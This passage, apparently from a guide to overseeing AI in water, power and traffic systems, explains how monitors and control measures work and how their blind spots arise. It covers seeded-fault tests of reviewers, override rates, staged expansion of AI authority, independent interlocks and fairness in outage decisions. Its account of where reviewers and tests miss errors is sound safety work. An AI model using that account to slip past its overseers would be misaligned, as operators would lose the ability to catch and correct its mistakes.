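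Hiring differs greatly from running a waterworks, but waterworks supervisors have preferences too. A supervisor who dislikes low reservoirs might reject sound schedules that lower them, yet miss a faulty sensor. If the company counted only rejections, it would wrongly think this supervisor was vigilant.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

A reviewer can also make a safe situation dangerous. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and gave its preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

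The car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the agent replied, which might have made the road look open, but the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

The car escalated at the right moment to someone who could answer, yet the answer made things worse. Waymo had said that its cars could reject such advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, found that all seven claimed their systems would ignore dangerous guidance. It cited the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The report also raised the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated information over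 a slow connection. Waymo's average one-way delay to its US agents is 150 milliseconds, so an ordinary delay seems unlikely to explain the answer.

Waymo had already tried to fix a related fault. Its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and moved off before the bus had turned off its signals, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator. Waymo finished installing new software in November 2025, two months before the Austin incident. In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix was adequate for 2,895 cars, because most of the reported violations had happened after it (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). It's unclear how many of those violations involved a remote agent. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff intervene,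 so outsiders can't calculate how often those staff are wrong.

If the invented company's reviewers got 1% of its 43,800 referrals a year wrong, they would make 438 errors. Many would be harmless, but some would restart equipment that the AI had rightly stopped. The company therefore requires a second person to agree before the AI resumes despite contrary evidence from an independent sensor. For example, if a reviewer says a reservoir's level sensors are working while they still differ by 80 centimetres, the site stays on conventional control until a second person has checked.

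### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

Failures like these raise the question of whether governments should rely on human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and when the algorithm does harm, frontline staff take the blame instead of the agency or supplier.

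Green would make institutions responsible for oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

The EU's data protection supervisor shares some of this concern, warning that adding a person doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025). It still thinks oversight can be effective if organisations structure it carefully.

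*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a theory that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. At the invented company, this means that a reviewer can stop the AI, can see readings that don't come from it, is alert enough to use them, and wants to prevent harm more than to clear the queue. A reviewer who lacks any one of these won't be effective, even with the other three.

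Partly in response to laws such as the EU's AI Act, Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results than either people or AI alone. The meta-analyses show that the third is difficult. But a control room may need only the first two, because a reviewer can prevent a flood without achieving the third.

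Oversight does sometimes work. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine says that child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But in the writers' own experiment, people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of the algorithm. The article argues that the EU's AI Act should mandate tests of human oversight.

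Green's proposal and a legal duty to test would both require evidence that oversight works. That evidence is easier to get at a water company than in many of the government settings Green discusses. A court may wait years to learn whether a prediction about a defendant was right, and may never learn what would have happened if it had decided differently. A water company can check a chlorine dose within minutes, so it has less excuse for assuming that its reviewers are effective.

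### How to run the test

A seeded fault is a harmless AI error that a company inserts on purpose to test whether people notice it. Airport software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. The invented company follows these steps.

1. **Choose the faults.** Engineers take them from past incidents, near misses and the ways each trigger can fail. They write down the correct response and the deadline beforehand, and confirm that a reviewer could detect the fault with the information on the screen.
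2. **Make them harmless.** The software discards any command that results from a seeded fault, even if the reviewer approves it.
3. **Hide the timing.** Reviewers know that the company runs tests, but nobody on shift knows when. A test manager elsewhere can cancel a fault if a real emergency begins.
4. **Include correct decisions.** Some test cases show the AI making an unusual but sound choice, or rightly refusing to proceed. These reveal reviewers who reject everything unfamiliar, and those who would have given the answer that the agent gave in Austin.
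5. **Record the whole response.** The clock starts when the request joins the queue and stops when the reviewer's command takes effect. A correct answer after the deadline counts as a miss.
6. **Tell reviewers the result.** They learn the answer the same day, and the company uses the results to improve screens and training, not to discipline people.

Testing human supervision is harder because the AI acts before anyone reviews the decision. The company can show a fault on a copy of the control screens in its simulator. For a more realistic test, it can switch off a pump while the reservoir is full and see how long the operator takes to notice.

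The frequency of seeded faults affects the result. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images of cluttered objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A classroom exercise full of faults would therefore overstate the catch rate. The company inserts one seeded fault a day among its 120 real referrals, less than 1% of the total.

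Seeded faults cover only the errors that engineers have thought of, so the company also uses blind review. Each day, an engineer receives 20 real cases with the sensor readings but without the AI's choice, and writes down what they would do. A colleague investigates any important difference between the engineer's choice and the AI's. This takes two hours a day at six minutes per case.

Blind review of a random sample would find rare errors slowly. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 20 a day would include one error every 50 days on average. The company therefore draws half the sample from unusual conditions, such as very high demand, and keeps the other half random so it can still estimate the overall error rate.

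A second reviewer can catch only some of the errors the first one misses. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can correct ordinary human error, but doesn't help when reviewers lack the understanding needed to recognise the failure. If neither reviewer knows that a particular sensor sticks in cold weather, both will probably approve the schedule.

### How many faults to seed

Suppose the company wants to show that its reviewers catch at least 90% of seeded faults. If their true catch rate were exactly 90%, the chance that they would catch n faults in a row would be:

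0.9 × 0.9 × ... = 0.9ⁿ

Reviewers who catch 90% of faults have a 5.2% chance of catching all of 28 faults and a 4.7% chance of catching all of 29. Reviewers with a lower catch rate have an even smaller chance. So if reviewers catch 29 out of 29, the company can say with 95% confidence that their catch rate is at least 90%. The same method gives the number of faults needed for other targets.

| Catch rate to show with 95% confidence | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
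|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The company has to choose the number of faults and permitted misses before the test starts. If it planned to require 29 catches in a row, but after one miss extended the test to 46 faults and allowed that miss, reviewers who truly catch 90% of faults would have about a 7% chance of passing, not 5%. Repeating the whole 29-fault test until they pass is worse, because the same reviewers would have a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

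Even reviewers who catch 95% of faults have only a 23% chance of passing a test that requires them to catch 29 in a row, so a single miss doesn't show that their catch rate is below 90%. The company could distinguish good reviewers from mediocre ones more reliably with a longer test that allows more misses.

At one fault a day, the test takes 29 days, but it only measures the group as a whole. The company has ten reviewers, two on each of five shift teams. If nine catch 98% of faults and the tenth catches half, the average is still 93%. Testing each of them on 29 faults would take 290 days. The average could also hide a weakness on one type of fault, since reviewers might catch every wrong dose and miss every stuck sensor. The company gives priority to the types of fault that could do the most harm and tests those separately.

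The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent and conditions stay the same. Ten faults on one quiet night are weak evidence of how well people would catch errors in a storm, so the company adds some faults to its storm rehearsals and reports those results separately.

### What a low override rate means

Companies often track how many AI decisions people override because the figure is easy to collect, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose the invented company's reviewers override 114 of 12,000 referrals over 100 days, slightly less than 1%, and every override is correct. Two very different situations could produce that figure.

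| | Good AI, attentive reviewers | Poor AI, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions referred | 120 | 1,140 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 95% | 10% |
| Correct overrides | 114 | 114 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 6 | 1,026 |

Seeded faults can distinguish the two, because they give an estimate of the catch rate that doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong. Dividing the correct overrides by that rate then gives an estimate of the AI's errors:

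114 ÷ 0.95 = 120, or 114 ÷ 0.10 = 1,140

The estimate is reliable only if the seeded faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, the company will overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch and so underestimate how many the AI makes.

Some overrides will also be mistaken, so the company has an engineer judge a sample of overridden decisions without knowing which came from the AI and which from the reviewer. It reports both the share of the AI's wrong decisions that reviewers override and the share of its right decisions that they override, because a reviewer who rejects everything would score 100% on both.

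The company compares these rates each month. If overrides become rarer while reviewers keep catching seeded faults, the AI has probably improved. If the catch rate falls as well, the reviewers are probably paying less attention. The company then looks at their workload and screens before it trusts the AI with anything more.

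## Decide who bears the cost when efficiency, safety and fairness conflict

Seeded faults and blind reviews test whether the AI does what the invented company wants, but they can't show whether those goals are right. An AI told to save electricity may do so perfectly and still leave one district with low water pressure every evening.

### Three conflicts and who should settle them

| Conflict | Example at the invented company | Who supplies the facts | Who decides |
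|---|---|---|---|
| Speed against checking | Closing a trunk main now or waiting for approval | Engineers | Executives, among the options that pass the time test |
| Average service against rare disaster | Keeping reservoirs low to save electricity or full in case of a fire | Engineers | The regulator sets a minimum, and executives may exceed it |
| Total benefit against its distribution | Restoring the most homes first or the homes that have waited longest | Engineers and the people affected | The regulator, after hearing the people affected |

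Engineers can mostly settle the first conflict with the time test, which rules out waiting for approval when a main bursts. Executives then decide how much to spend on reviewers or equipment.

Setting a minimum reservoir level is hard because the facts are uncertain and different people gain and lose. Suppose a water company could save $400,000 a year by keeping its reservoirs lower. Once in 50 years, a large fire would start while the nearest reservoir was low, and the missing water would add $15 million of damage. That averages $300,000 a year, so the lower level looks better by $100,000 a year. If such a fire came every 30 years, the average loss would be $500,000 a year, and keeping the reservoirs fuller would be better by $100,000. Nobody can estimate the frequency that precisely. All customers would share the saving, while the people near the fire would bear most of the loss, so the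 company shouldn't set the minimum alone.

In the third conflict, engineers can calculate what each option costs, but they can't determine by measurement who should wait. Customers can't easily change water companies if they dislike the decision. They also know things the company doesn't, such as which block of flats loses its upper-floor supply whenever pressure drops.

### Wildfire shutoffs

California's power companies face the second and third conflicts together when they switch off lines that might start a fire in dangerous weather. Vilgalys (2023), in *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk*, describes how the three largest investor-owned utilities choose. Their experts use machine-learning models and simulations to predict where a fire could start and spread. In simplified form, the utility cuts the power if:

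chance of ignition × damage from the fire > cost of the outage

People make the decisions, using the models' output as advice. PG&E's report on one January 2025 shutoff (PG&E, 2025) describes how the company's meteorologists identified possible fire weather in forecast models and notified the acting emergency commander.

California law gives utilities a strong reason to avoid fires by making them pay for the damage their equipment causes. PG&E declared bankruptcy in 2019 after facing billions of dollars in such costs. Customers bear much of the losses from an outage, which may tempt a utility to cut power too readily. It is therefore useful that state law requires utilities to document how they weighed the disruption of a shutoff against its benefit.

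Shutoffs can also spread quickly when a utility changes its view of the risk. LAist reported that nearly 526,000 Southern California Edison customers had safety shutoffs by 1 August 2025, compared with about 137,000 in all of 2024. Edison had added 130,000 customers to its risk zone, and two wet years had left more vegetation to burn.

Estimating the cost of the outage involves an unstated judgement about fairness. Vilgalys found that utilities treat this cost as proportional to the number of customers affected or to the total minutes they are without power. Either way, a home with a ventilator counts the same as an empty holiday home. According to a California State Assembly committee paper, Edison was considering cutting off power to more than 400,000 customers before the January 2025 fires, including over 10,000 who were medically compromised.

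The value a utility places on each customer's outage can decide whether it cuts the power, even when its fire model stays the same. Suppose a line has a 0.1% chance of starting a $50 million fire, so the expected damage is $50,000. The line serves 2,000 customers, and the utility values each one's outage at $20, or $40,000 in total, so it cuts the power. But if 100 of those customers depend on medical equipment and the utility values their outages at $200 each, the total rises to $58,000 and the power stays on.

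Economists often use the "value of lost load", the price customers would pay to avoid an outage. PSE Healthy Energy's *Equity in Energy Resilience Report* (2024) objects that this measure mainly reflects economic losses in outages shorter than 24 hours. The measure may also undervalue poorer households, who can't pay as much to avoid an outage.

Vilgalys compared shutoffs from 2013 to 2021 and found that two of the three utilities used them more often on circuits serving poorer areas. The results were similar after accounting for weather and population. This doesn't prove that the utilities or their models were biased, because Vilgalys had no data on how much the utilities had invested in each circuit and could not estimate the damage each fire would have done. PSE Healthy Energy (2023) found that people across the income range had experienced shutoffs, though it expects poorer communities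 to suffer more from them.

A utility may sometimes be able to make fairer power shutoffs with very little added wildfire risk. *Sharing the Load* (Molzahn, 2022) simulated shutoffs during California's 2021 fire season and pointed out that many combinations of power lines can reduce the risk by about the same amount while cutting off different communities. If a utility always picks the combination that scores slightly better, the same people may lose power repeatedly.

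### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, offer a way to measure what a fairer choice costs. They compare it with the allocation that produces the largest total benefit:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair allocation) ÷ largest total

Suppose a storm cuts power to 16,000 homes in a dense district and 1,600 in a sparse one. A repair crew has four hours and can restore 1,000 homes an hour in the dense district or 400 in the sparse one. Spending all four hours in the dense district restores 4,000 homes. Splitting the time equally restores 2,000 homes there and 800 in the sparse district, for a total of 2,800, which is 30% fewer.

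Other definitions of fairness give other prices.

| Rule | Hours in dense and sparse districts | Homes restored in each | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the most homes | 4 and 0 | 4,000 and 0 | 4,000 | 0% |
| Restore the same share of each district | 3.2 and 0.8 | 3,200 and 320 | 3,520 | 12% |
| Spend the same time in each district | 2 and 2 | 2,000 and 800 | 2,800 | 30% |
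| Restore the same number of homes in each | 1.14 and 2.86 | 1,143 and 1,143 | 2,286 | 43% |

Bertsimas and colleagues study two definitions of fairness. An allocation is proportionally fair if no change would produce percentage gains for some parties that add up to more than the percentage losses for others. Equal time meets this test here, because moving 12 minutes from one district to the other would give one a 10% gain and the other a 10% loss. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Under this definition, the company would choose the second row if it compares the share of homes restored, with a 12% loss in efficiency, and the last row if it compares the number, with a 43% loss.

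A company could also give some homes extra weight. The crew would go to the sparse district first only if a home there counted more than 2.5 times as much as a home in the dense district (1,000 ÷ 400).

The tradeoff also depends on the period over which the company measures it. If the crew works until everyone has power, starting with the dense district leaves the whole sparse district without power for 16 hours. Starting with the sparse district makes every home in the dense district wait four hours longer and raises the total hours that homes spend without power by about 24%. A regulator might reasonably accept either result, but should see both figures before choosing.

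### Who loses power in real outages

Power companies commonly restore essential services first, then send crews wherever they can reconnect the most customers, according to *Grid development for energy justice and a just transition*. This is close to the first row of the table. Puerto Rico's crews generally followed such a rule after Hurricane Maria in 2017. *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* found that the crews prioritised urban areas over rural ones and blocks of flats over detached houses.

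Outages can be unequal before any repair crew is sent. In *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues (2026) used satellite images of night-time light to study 30 hurricanes across 18 US states. They ranked neighbourhoods by an index of racial minority status and limited English. A neighbourhood's chance of a detectable outage was 3.47 percentage points higher for every ten percentile points it moved up the index. The difference fell to 0.70 points after they accounted for tree cover and paved surfaces. Areas with more mobile homes, crowded housing and households without cars also recovered more slowly.

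*High-resolution analysis of power outages and extreme weather events exposes environmental injustice* attributes more of the disparity in outages to restoration. It covers 18 months in California, Texas and Georgia, and finds that power was restored more slowly in minority communities. Black, Hispanic and low-income areas had worse outages than other areas of similar density, and the paper finds little sign that greater exposure to hazards or past underinvestment explained the gap.

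The two studies measure different things, since satellites detect streetlights and shop signs as well as homes. Neither can fully separate the effects of repair decisions from those of the local network's condition. A company should therefore track who loses service, how badly and for how long. A fairer repair order won't help much if one district's pipes or wires fail more often.

Even a rule that looks neutral can favour some districts. In Tallahassee, Florida, officials prioritised repairs after Hurricane Michael in 2018 largely by the number of requests from each area. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that areas with ten or fewer requests had outages 34% longer than areas with more. Poorer areas also tended to wait longer. The researchers attribute the low number of requests partly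 to residents not knowing how to send them.

None of these real outages involved an allocation made by AI. But an AI trained to follow Tallahassee's past decisions could learn to repeat them, even without data on income.

### What fairer rules cost in simulations

*Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) used mathematical optimisation, not a learned model, to plan repairs over 24 hours on a simulated grid with 33 connection points, six broken lines and ten repair workers. The cheapest plan left one small area without power for 17 hours. A plan using max-min fairness, which prioritises the worst-off area, cut this to 10 hours by repairing that area's line sooner, but customers in a larger area lost more of their evening supply.

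The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the average share of demand that the grid met at the worst-served point.

| Plan | Price of fairness, in electricity supplied | Increase in cost | Demand met at the worst-served point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Fairer, within a cost limit | 1.0% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Proportional fairness | 6.0% | 54% | 38% |
| A stricter rule, short of max-min | 9.7% | 88% | 58% |
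| Max-min fairness | 5.8% | 52% | 58% |

A company could accurately describe the max-min plan as a 6% drop in supply or a 52% increase in cost. The percentages differ so much because the model assigns a cost of $2,000 to each megawatt-hour that isn't delivered, but only $73 to each one generated. The regulator should ask for both figures.

Stricter fairness did not always cost more. The max-min plan cost less than the next-strictest rule, partly because the fairness rules compare shares of demand while the price depends on the total amount. When Mao and colleagues gave every point the same demand, the price no longer fell as the rules became stricter. For a company with a limited budget, the plan in the second row may be the most useful, because it gave the worst-served customers much more power for 8.6% more money. These results come from one small grid, and a real network could give quite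 different ones.

Jiang and colleagues used the Tallahassee data to test an AI that learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, how to send a simulated repair team around 55 areas. Its goals were to keep outages short and to limit the gap between income groups. The average outage fell from 57.5 hours under the city's actual repair order to 45.8, and their measure of inequality fell by half. The fairer plan was also faster because the city's order was far from efficient. This result doesn't show how much speed is lost by making a plan fairer, because that would require a comparison with the fastest possible plan.

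A fairness rule can also fail to help the people it should protect. *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (Pollack, Piansky and colleagues, 2024) used optimisation to choose which lines to bury on a synthetic Texas grid. It modelled a rule based on a former US policy that aimed to send 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. The rule failed to reduce outages for Indigenous groups, probably because the index that defined "disadvantaged" combined too many factors over too large an area.

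*Managing Wildfire Risk and Promoting Equity through Optimal Configuration of Networked Microgrids* (2023) raises a similar problem, because a single score for a neighbourhood can't show who there relies on powered medical equipment. A company that wants to protect those people should keep a list of them rather than rely on a general index.

### How escalation thresholds can disadvantage a district

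Escalation thresholds also affect how service is distributed. Under the hypothetical company's cost rule, the AI is less likely to ask a person where an error costs less. The usual threshold of 0.25% assumes that a bad schedule costs $20,000, which is true in a dense district. In a sparse district that needs fewer water tankers, a bad schedule might cost only $5,000, which would raise the threshold to 1%.

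Suppose the AI is considering a change with a 0.8% chance of being wrong. In the dense district it asks a reviewer, who catches 80% of errors, so the risk to customers falls to 0.16%. In the sparse district it acts alone, so customers there face five times the risk. Asking there too would cost $40 and prevent an average of $32 in damage (0.8% × 80% × $5,000). Equal protection would cost the company a net $8 each time, but it decides to use the 0.25% threshold everywhere anyway.

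Too many referrals can be just as unfair. An old district with few sensors will trigger more referrals than a new one, because the AI has less data there and the sensors disagree more often. This hardly matters on a normal day, when most referrals reach a reviewer immediately. During the storm, each ten-site district produces about 21 decisions an hour. If the AI refers 60% of them in the old district and 20% in the new one, the old district adds about 13 an hour to the queue and the new one about 4. The old district gets more late answers and spends more time on conventional control, even though the company applied the same triggers to both.

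Reviewers are unlikely to notice either pattern because they see one request at a time. Even if they notice one, they may not correct it, as the European experiment on hiring and lending suggests.

Jiang and colleagues found that their model's estimates of repair time were less reliable for low-income areas, where past repair times varied more. To address this, they calibrated the estimates separately for each income group. They also warn that reinforcement learning tends to favour actions with more certain results, which could give lower priority to areas with less reliable estimates.

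The invented company calibrates its AI by district for the same reason. Each ten-site district produces 250 decisions a day, so an error rate of one in a thousand means only about 90 errors a year. The company therefore needs months of data to detect a difference between districts. In the meantime, it adds sensors where the AI escalates decisions most often.

### The Right-to-Override proposal

Most rules on human oversight give the power to stop an AI to the company running it. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, would extend it to public bodies, for AI that controls buildings, power and traffic. The proposal has three levels:

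- A duty engineer can stop the AI for up to four hours if there is an immediate risk to safety or to the system.
- A city official can pause it for up to 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality cross an agreed threshold.
- A standing civic board that includes community representatives can suspend it for up to 30 days if the harm is serious, persistent or systemic. The board must give public notice and require a plan to fix the problem.

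Any resident can request an override, but only the official or the board can order the longer ones. They must cite a measure that has crossed its threshold. The main measure of fairness is a disparity ratio:

disparity = (group's harm ÷ group's demand) ÷ (everyone else's harm ÷ everyone else's demand)

For power cuts, harm is the electricity customers needed but didn't get. Mushkani suggests a threshold of 1.2, which means a group is losing a share of its demand 20% larger than everyone else's, but would let each city choose its own. An override can only switch the system to a fallback that engineers have already tested. After each override, the city publishes a notice, logs and a report. Before an AI goes live, engineers run it without letting it control anything and rehearse the overrides with residents' groups.

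| System | Fallback | Benefit in simulation | Cost in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Rotating cuts with a limit on disparity; clinics and lifts exempt | Protected customers' unserved energy fell from 49.7 to 14.2 megawatt-hours | Other customers' unserved energy rose from 26.8 to 62.3 megawatt-hours |
| Buildings | Comfortable temperature and fresh air while people are inside | Older people avoided two uncomfortable hours | 77 kilowatt-hours of extra energy |
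| Traffic | Fixed signal timing with a walk phase in every cycle; priority for buses | Median pedestrian wait fell from 90 to 56 seconds | Average vehicle delay rose by 6 seconds |

All of this evidence comes from simulations on synthetic data. City staff and community groups helped choose the measures and rehearse the procedures, but they supplied no operating records and didn't endorse the thresholds. In the power simulation, the original controller put protected customers at a disadvantage by design, so a large improvement was easy to achieve. Total power cuts stayed the same, so the "price of fairness" was zero by Bertsimas and colleagues' measure, but other customers lost more than twice as much electricity as before.

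A fallback that keeps disparity below the limit at every moment can still exceed the limit over a longer period, although Mushkani also offers a proof that it cannot. Suppose protected customers and everyone else each need 100 units of power in the first hour, and both groups lose half. In the second hour, protected customers need 20 units and everyone else needs 400, and both lose 5%. The groups lose equal shares in each hour, but over both hours protected customers lose 42.5% of their demand and everyone else loses 14%, a disparity of about 3. A city should therefore also limit the disparity in the running totals.

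### Objections to giving outsiders an override

A civic board can't meet in time to deal with a burst main or a wrong chlorine dose. Mushkani leaves emergencies to the duty engineer, so the board's slowness mostly limits which problems the longer overrides can address. They suit recurring problems, such as the same district losing pressure every evening.

Engineers might object that board members don't understand hydraulics. Allowing only tested fallbacks is a reasonable answer, but a tested fallback may be safe for only a few hours. At the invented company, a 30-day suspension would be workable for pump scheduling, because the float switches can take over, but dangerous for chlorine dosing.

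Capture by organised groups is a more serious risk. In Tallahassee, the areas that sent the most requests got help sooner, and a right to request overrides could favour the same kind of area. Mushkani acknowledges that people might use overrides strategically. Requiring a measured disparity helps, provided the city measures every district rather than waiting for complaints. But whoever chooses the groups and thresholds still has considerable influence over the result.

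A threshold of 1.2 would also cause false alarms in small districts. If a district averages ten pressure failures a month and they occur independently, it will have 12 or more in about 30% of months by chance. The city would need several months of data, or a higher threshold, before it could fairly blame the AI.

The invented company accepts a limited version of the proposal. The city can pause AI pump scheduling in a district for up to 72 hours if the disparity in pressure failures has stayed above 1.2 for six months. If conventional control costs an extra $30 per site per hour, as the manual drills do, a pause at ten sites costs up to $21,600. Requests for longer pauses go to the regulator, which can hear from other districts before deciding. Each request must identify the customers who would get worse service as a result.

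## Widen or withdraw the AI's authority as deployment grows

The city can now take pump scheduling away from the invented company's AI for 72 hours. The company also needs its own rules for when the AI gains or loses authority and who can restore it.

### Five stages

At first the AI runs alongside the people doing the job. It receives live readings and records what it would have done, but nobody sees its choices and it can't send commands. It can then move on to advising, acting with human approval, acting under human supervision, and finally acting alone within operating limits. The company's register sets the furthest stage each action may reach. The AI may eventually schedule pumps alone, but it will always need approval to book maintenance and may only advise on returning a treatment works to supply.

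These are the company's rules for pump scheduling.

| Move | Evidence needed | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Start running unseen | The AI passes tests on recorded data and in the simulator | Duty engineer |
| Unseen to advice | 30 days with no dangerous error, and choices at least as good as the staff's in a blind comparison | Head of network operations |
| Advice to approval | Reviewers catch at least 90% of seeded faults | Head of network operations |
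| Approval to supervision | Operators notice and reverse bad schedules in time during drills | Head of network operations |
| Supervision to autonomy | A year of operation that includes a storm, and float switches that cope when engineers make the AI misbehave on purpose | Chief operating officer |

Every move after the first widens the AI's permissions, so it needs a second signature. The head of engineering signs because their performance isn't judged by how much electricity the AI saves.

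The AI harms nobody while its output is hidden, so it can run this way at all 120 sites at once. It needs only data exported from the OT network, which fits the preference of CISA and its co-authors for designs that push data out over those that give the AI lasting access. They also recommend testing on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware, before anything runs in production.

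Success at one stage is only partial evidence that the AI will succeed at the next. Suppose that, in the stage when staff don't see the AI's schedules, the AI would have wrongly kept a pump off at 2 p.m. Staff started the pump, so at 3 p.m. the AI received readings from a healthy reservoir and never had to deal with the results of its mistake. When reviewers must approve the schedules, they stop some bad ones, so a good month might be due to the AI or to the reviewers. Whenever a new stage lets the AI act, the company therefore starts with a single ten-site district.

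### What a clean month proves

In 30 days of running unseen, the AI makes 90,000 decisions. Suppose none is dangerous. The calculation for seeded faults works here too, with a shortcut for long runs. A clean run of n decisions has only a 5% chance of happening if the error rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ 90,000 = 1 in 30,000

The AI makes 1,095,000 decisions a year, so a month-long trial with no dangerous errors only shows, with 95% confidence, that it would make at most about 36 a year. The true number may be zero.

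A longer trial lowers the limit slowly. A year without errors would bring it down to three errors a year, and three such years would bring it down to one. Adding sites doesn't lower the limit on the yearly total, because a larger network produces more evidence but also more decisions that could go wrong.

Even the limit of 36 errors a year is optimistic, because it assumes that engineers recognise every dangerous error. If they would recognise only half, the limit rises to 73. If they checked only 20 randomly chosen decisions a day, they would have checked 600 after 30 days, and the limit would be about 5,500 errors a year.

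The rule also assumes that errors are independent and that the trial resembles the rest of the year. The company faces two severe storms a year on average. If they arrive at random, about 85% of 30-day trials will include neither. A trial in a mild June could include 90,000 decisions and still provide no information about the conditions in which the AI is most likely to fail.

### Independent limits, updates and new sites

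No affordable trial can show that dangerous errors are rare enough, so the company needs limits that work when the AI is wrong. Suppose that all 36 errors were chlorine overdoses. The valve that closes the outlet fails 0.5% of the time, so one overdose would reach customers about every five and a half years. A second interlock of the same quality, with its own analyser, would extend that to about 1,100 years if the two failed independently. The valve is also much easier to test than the AI, because staff can feed its analyser a false reading and see whether the valve closes. But these limits would not stop a wrong dose inside the permitted band.

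A model update weakens the old evidence because the company tested a different model. The company can recover some of that evidence by running the new version on the 90,000 recorded sets of readings. If the two versions disagree on 2% of them, engineers have 1,800 cases to examine, which takes 180 hours at six minutes each. Agreement on old readings doesn't show how the new version will handle new conditions, so the updated AI also runs for a period with its output hidden, then acts in one district before the others. CISA and its co-authors recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts. The company also logs the version number so it can match each piece of evidence to the right model.

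Adding new sites causes a similar problem. A clean month at ten sites covers 7,500 decisions, which is too few to rule out about 36 dangerous errors a year in that district. At the same error rate, the whole network could have 438 a year. This estimate assumes the other 110 sites resemble the first ten, which they won't if the pilot district is flat and the others have hilltop tanks.

### One right answer and consistent right answers

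An AI that is highly accurate on each decision can still make frequent errors if it makes many decisions. If it is right 99.9% of the time and makes 25 decisions a day at one site, it has a 97.5% chance of a day without errors. Across 120 such sites, that chance falls to 5%.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for models that work with language and images. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these results, they estimated how often a model would get a whole group right, with four tries at each question.

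The last column below, calculated from their single-try scores, gives the result if errors had fallen at random.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16 right if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Astra leads Opus by less than 7 points when models get one try at each question, and by 29 points when they must answer correctly on all 16 tries. All four models did better on the 16-try measure than random errors would predict, because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. This helps a company, since repeated testing can find questions that a model always gets wrong. On average, though, about half of the shortfall from a perfect 16-try score came from questions that a model answered correctly on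 some tries and not on others, which a single test can easily miss.

Passing one version of a question was also weak evidence that a model would pass the others. When one of the 12 best models failed any of a question's four versions, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. The invented company therefore writes each test request for its maintenance agent in four ways and runs each version four times. The agent passes that type of request only if all 16 answers are right.

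More reasoning time won't always fix a model's mistakes. Visual mistakes made up 73% of wrong answers. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-try score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. A maintenance agent that reads photographs of pressure gauges probably needs a second source for the reading more than it needs extra reasoning time.

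These scores overstate how often models fail at everyday requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their test models had got wrong. Individual human testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and nobody measured how consistent they would be over 16 tries. The results also have little bearing on a small predictive model that schedules pumps.

### Google's data-centre cooling

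Google moved an industrial AI from advice to direct control almost a decade ago. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that began in 2016 by recommending cooling settings, which staff checked and applied. Staff learned some better practices from it, such as spreading the load across more equipment. But they found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the AI could achieve the same energy savings without staff applying its recommendations.

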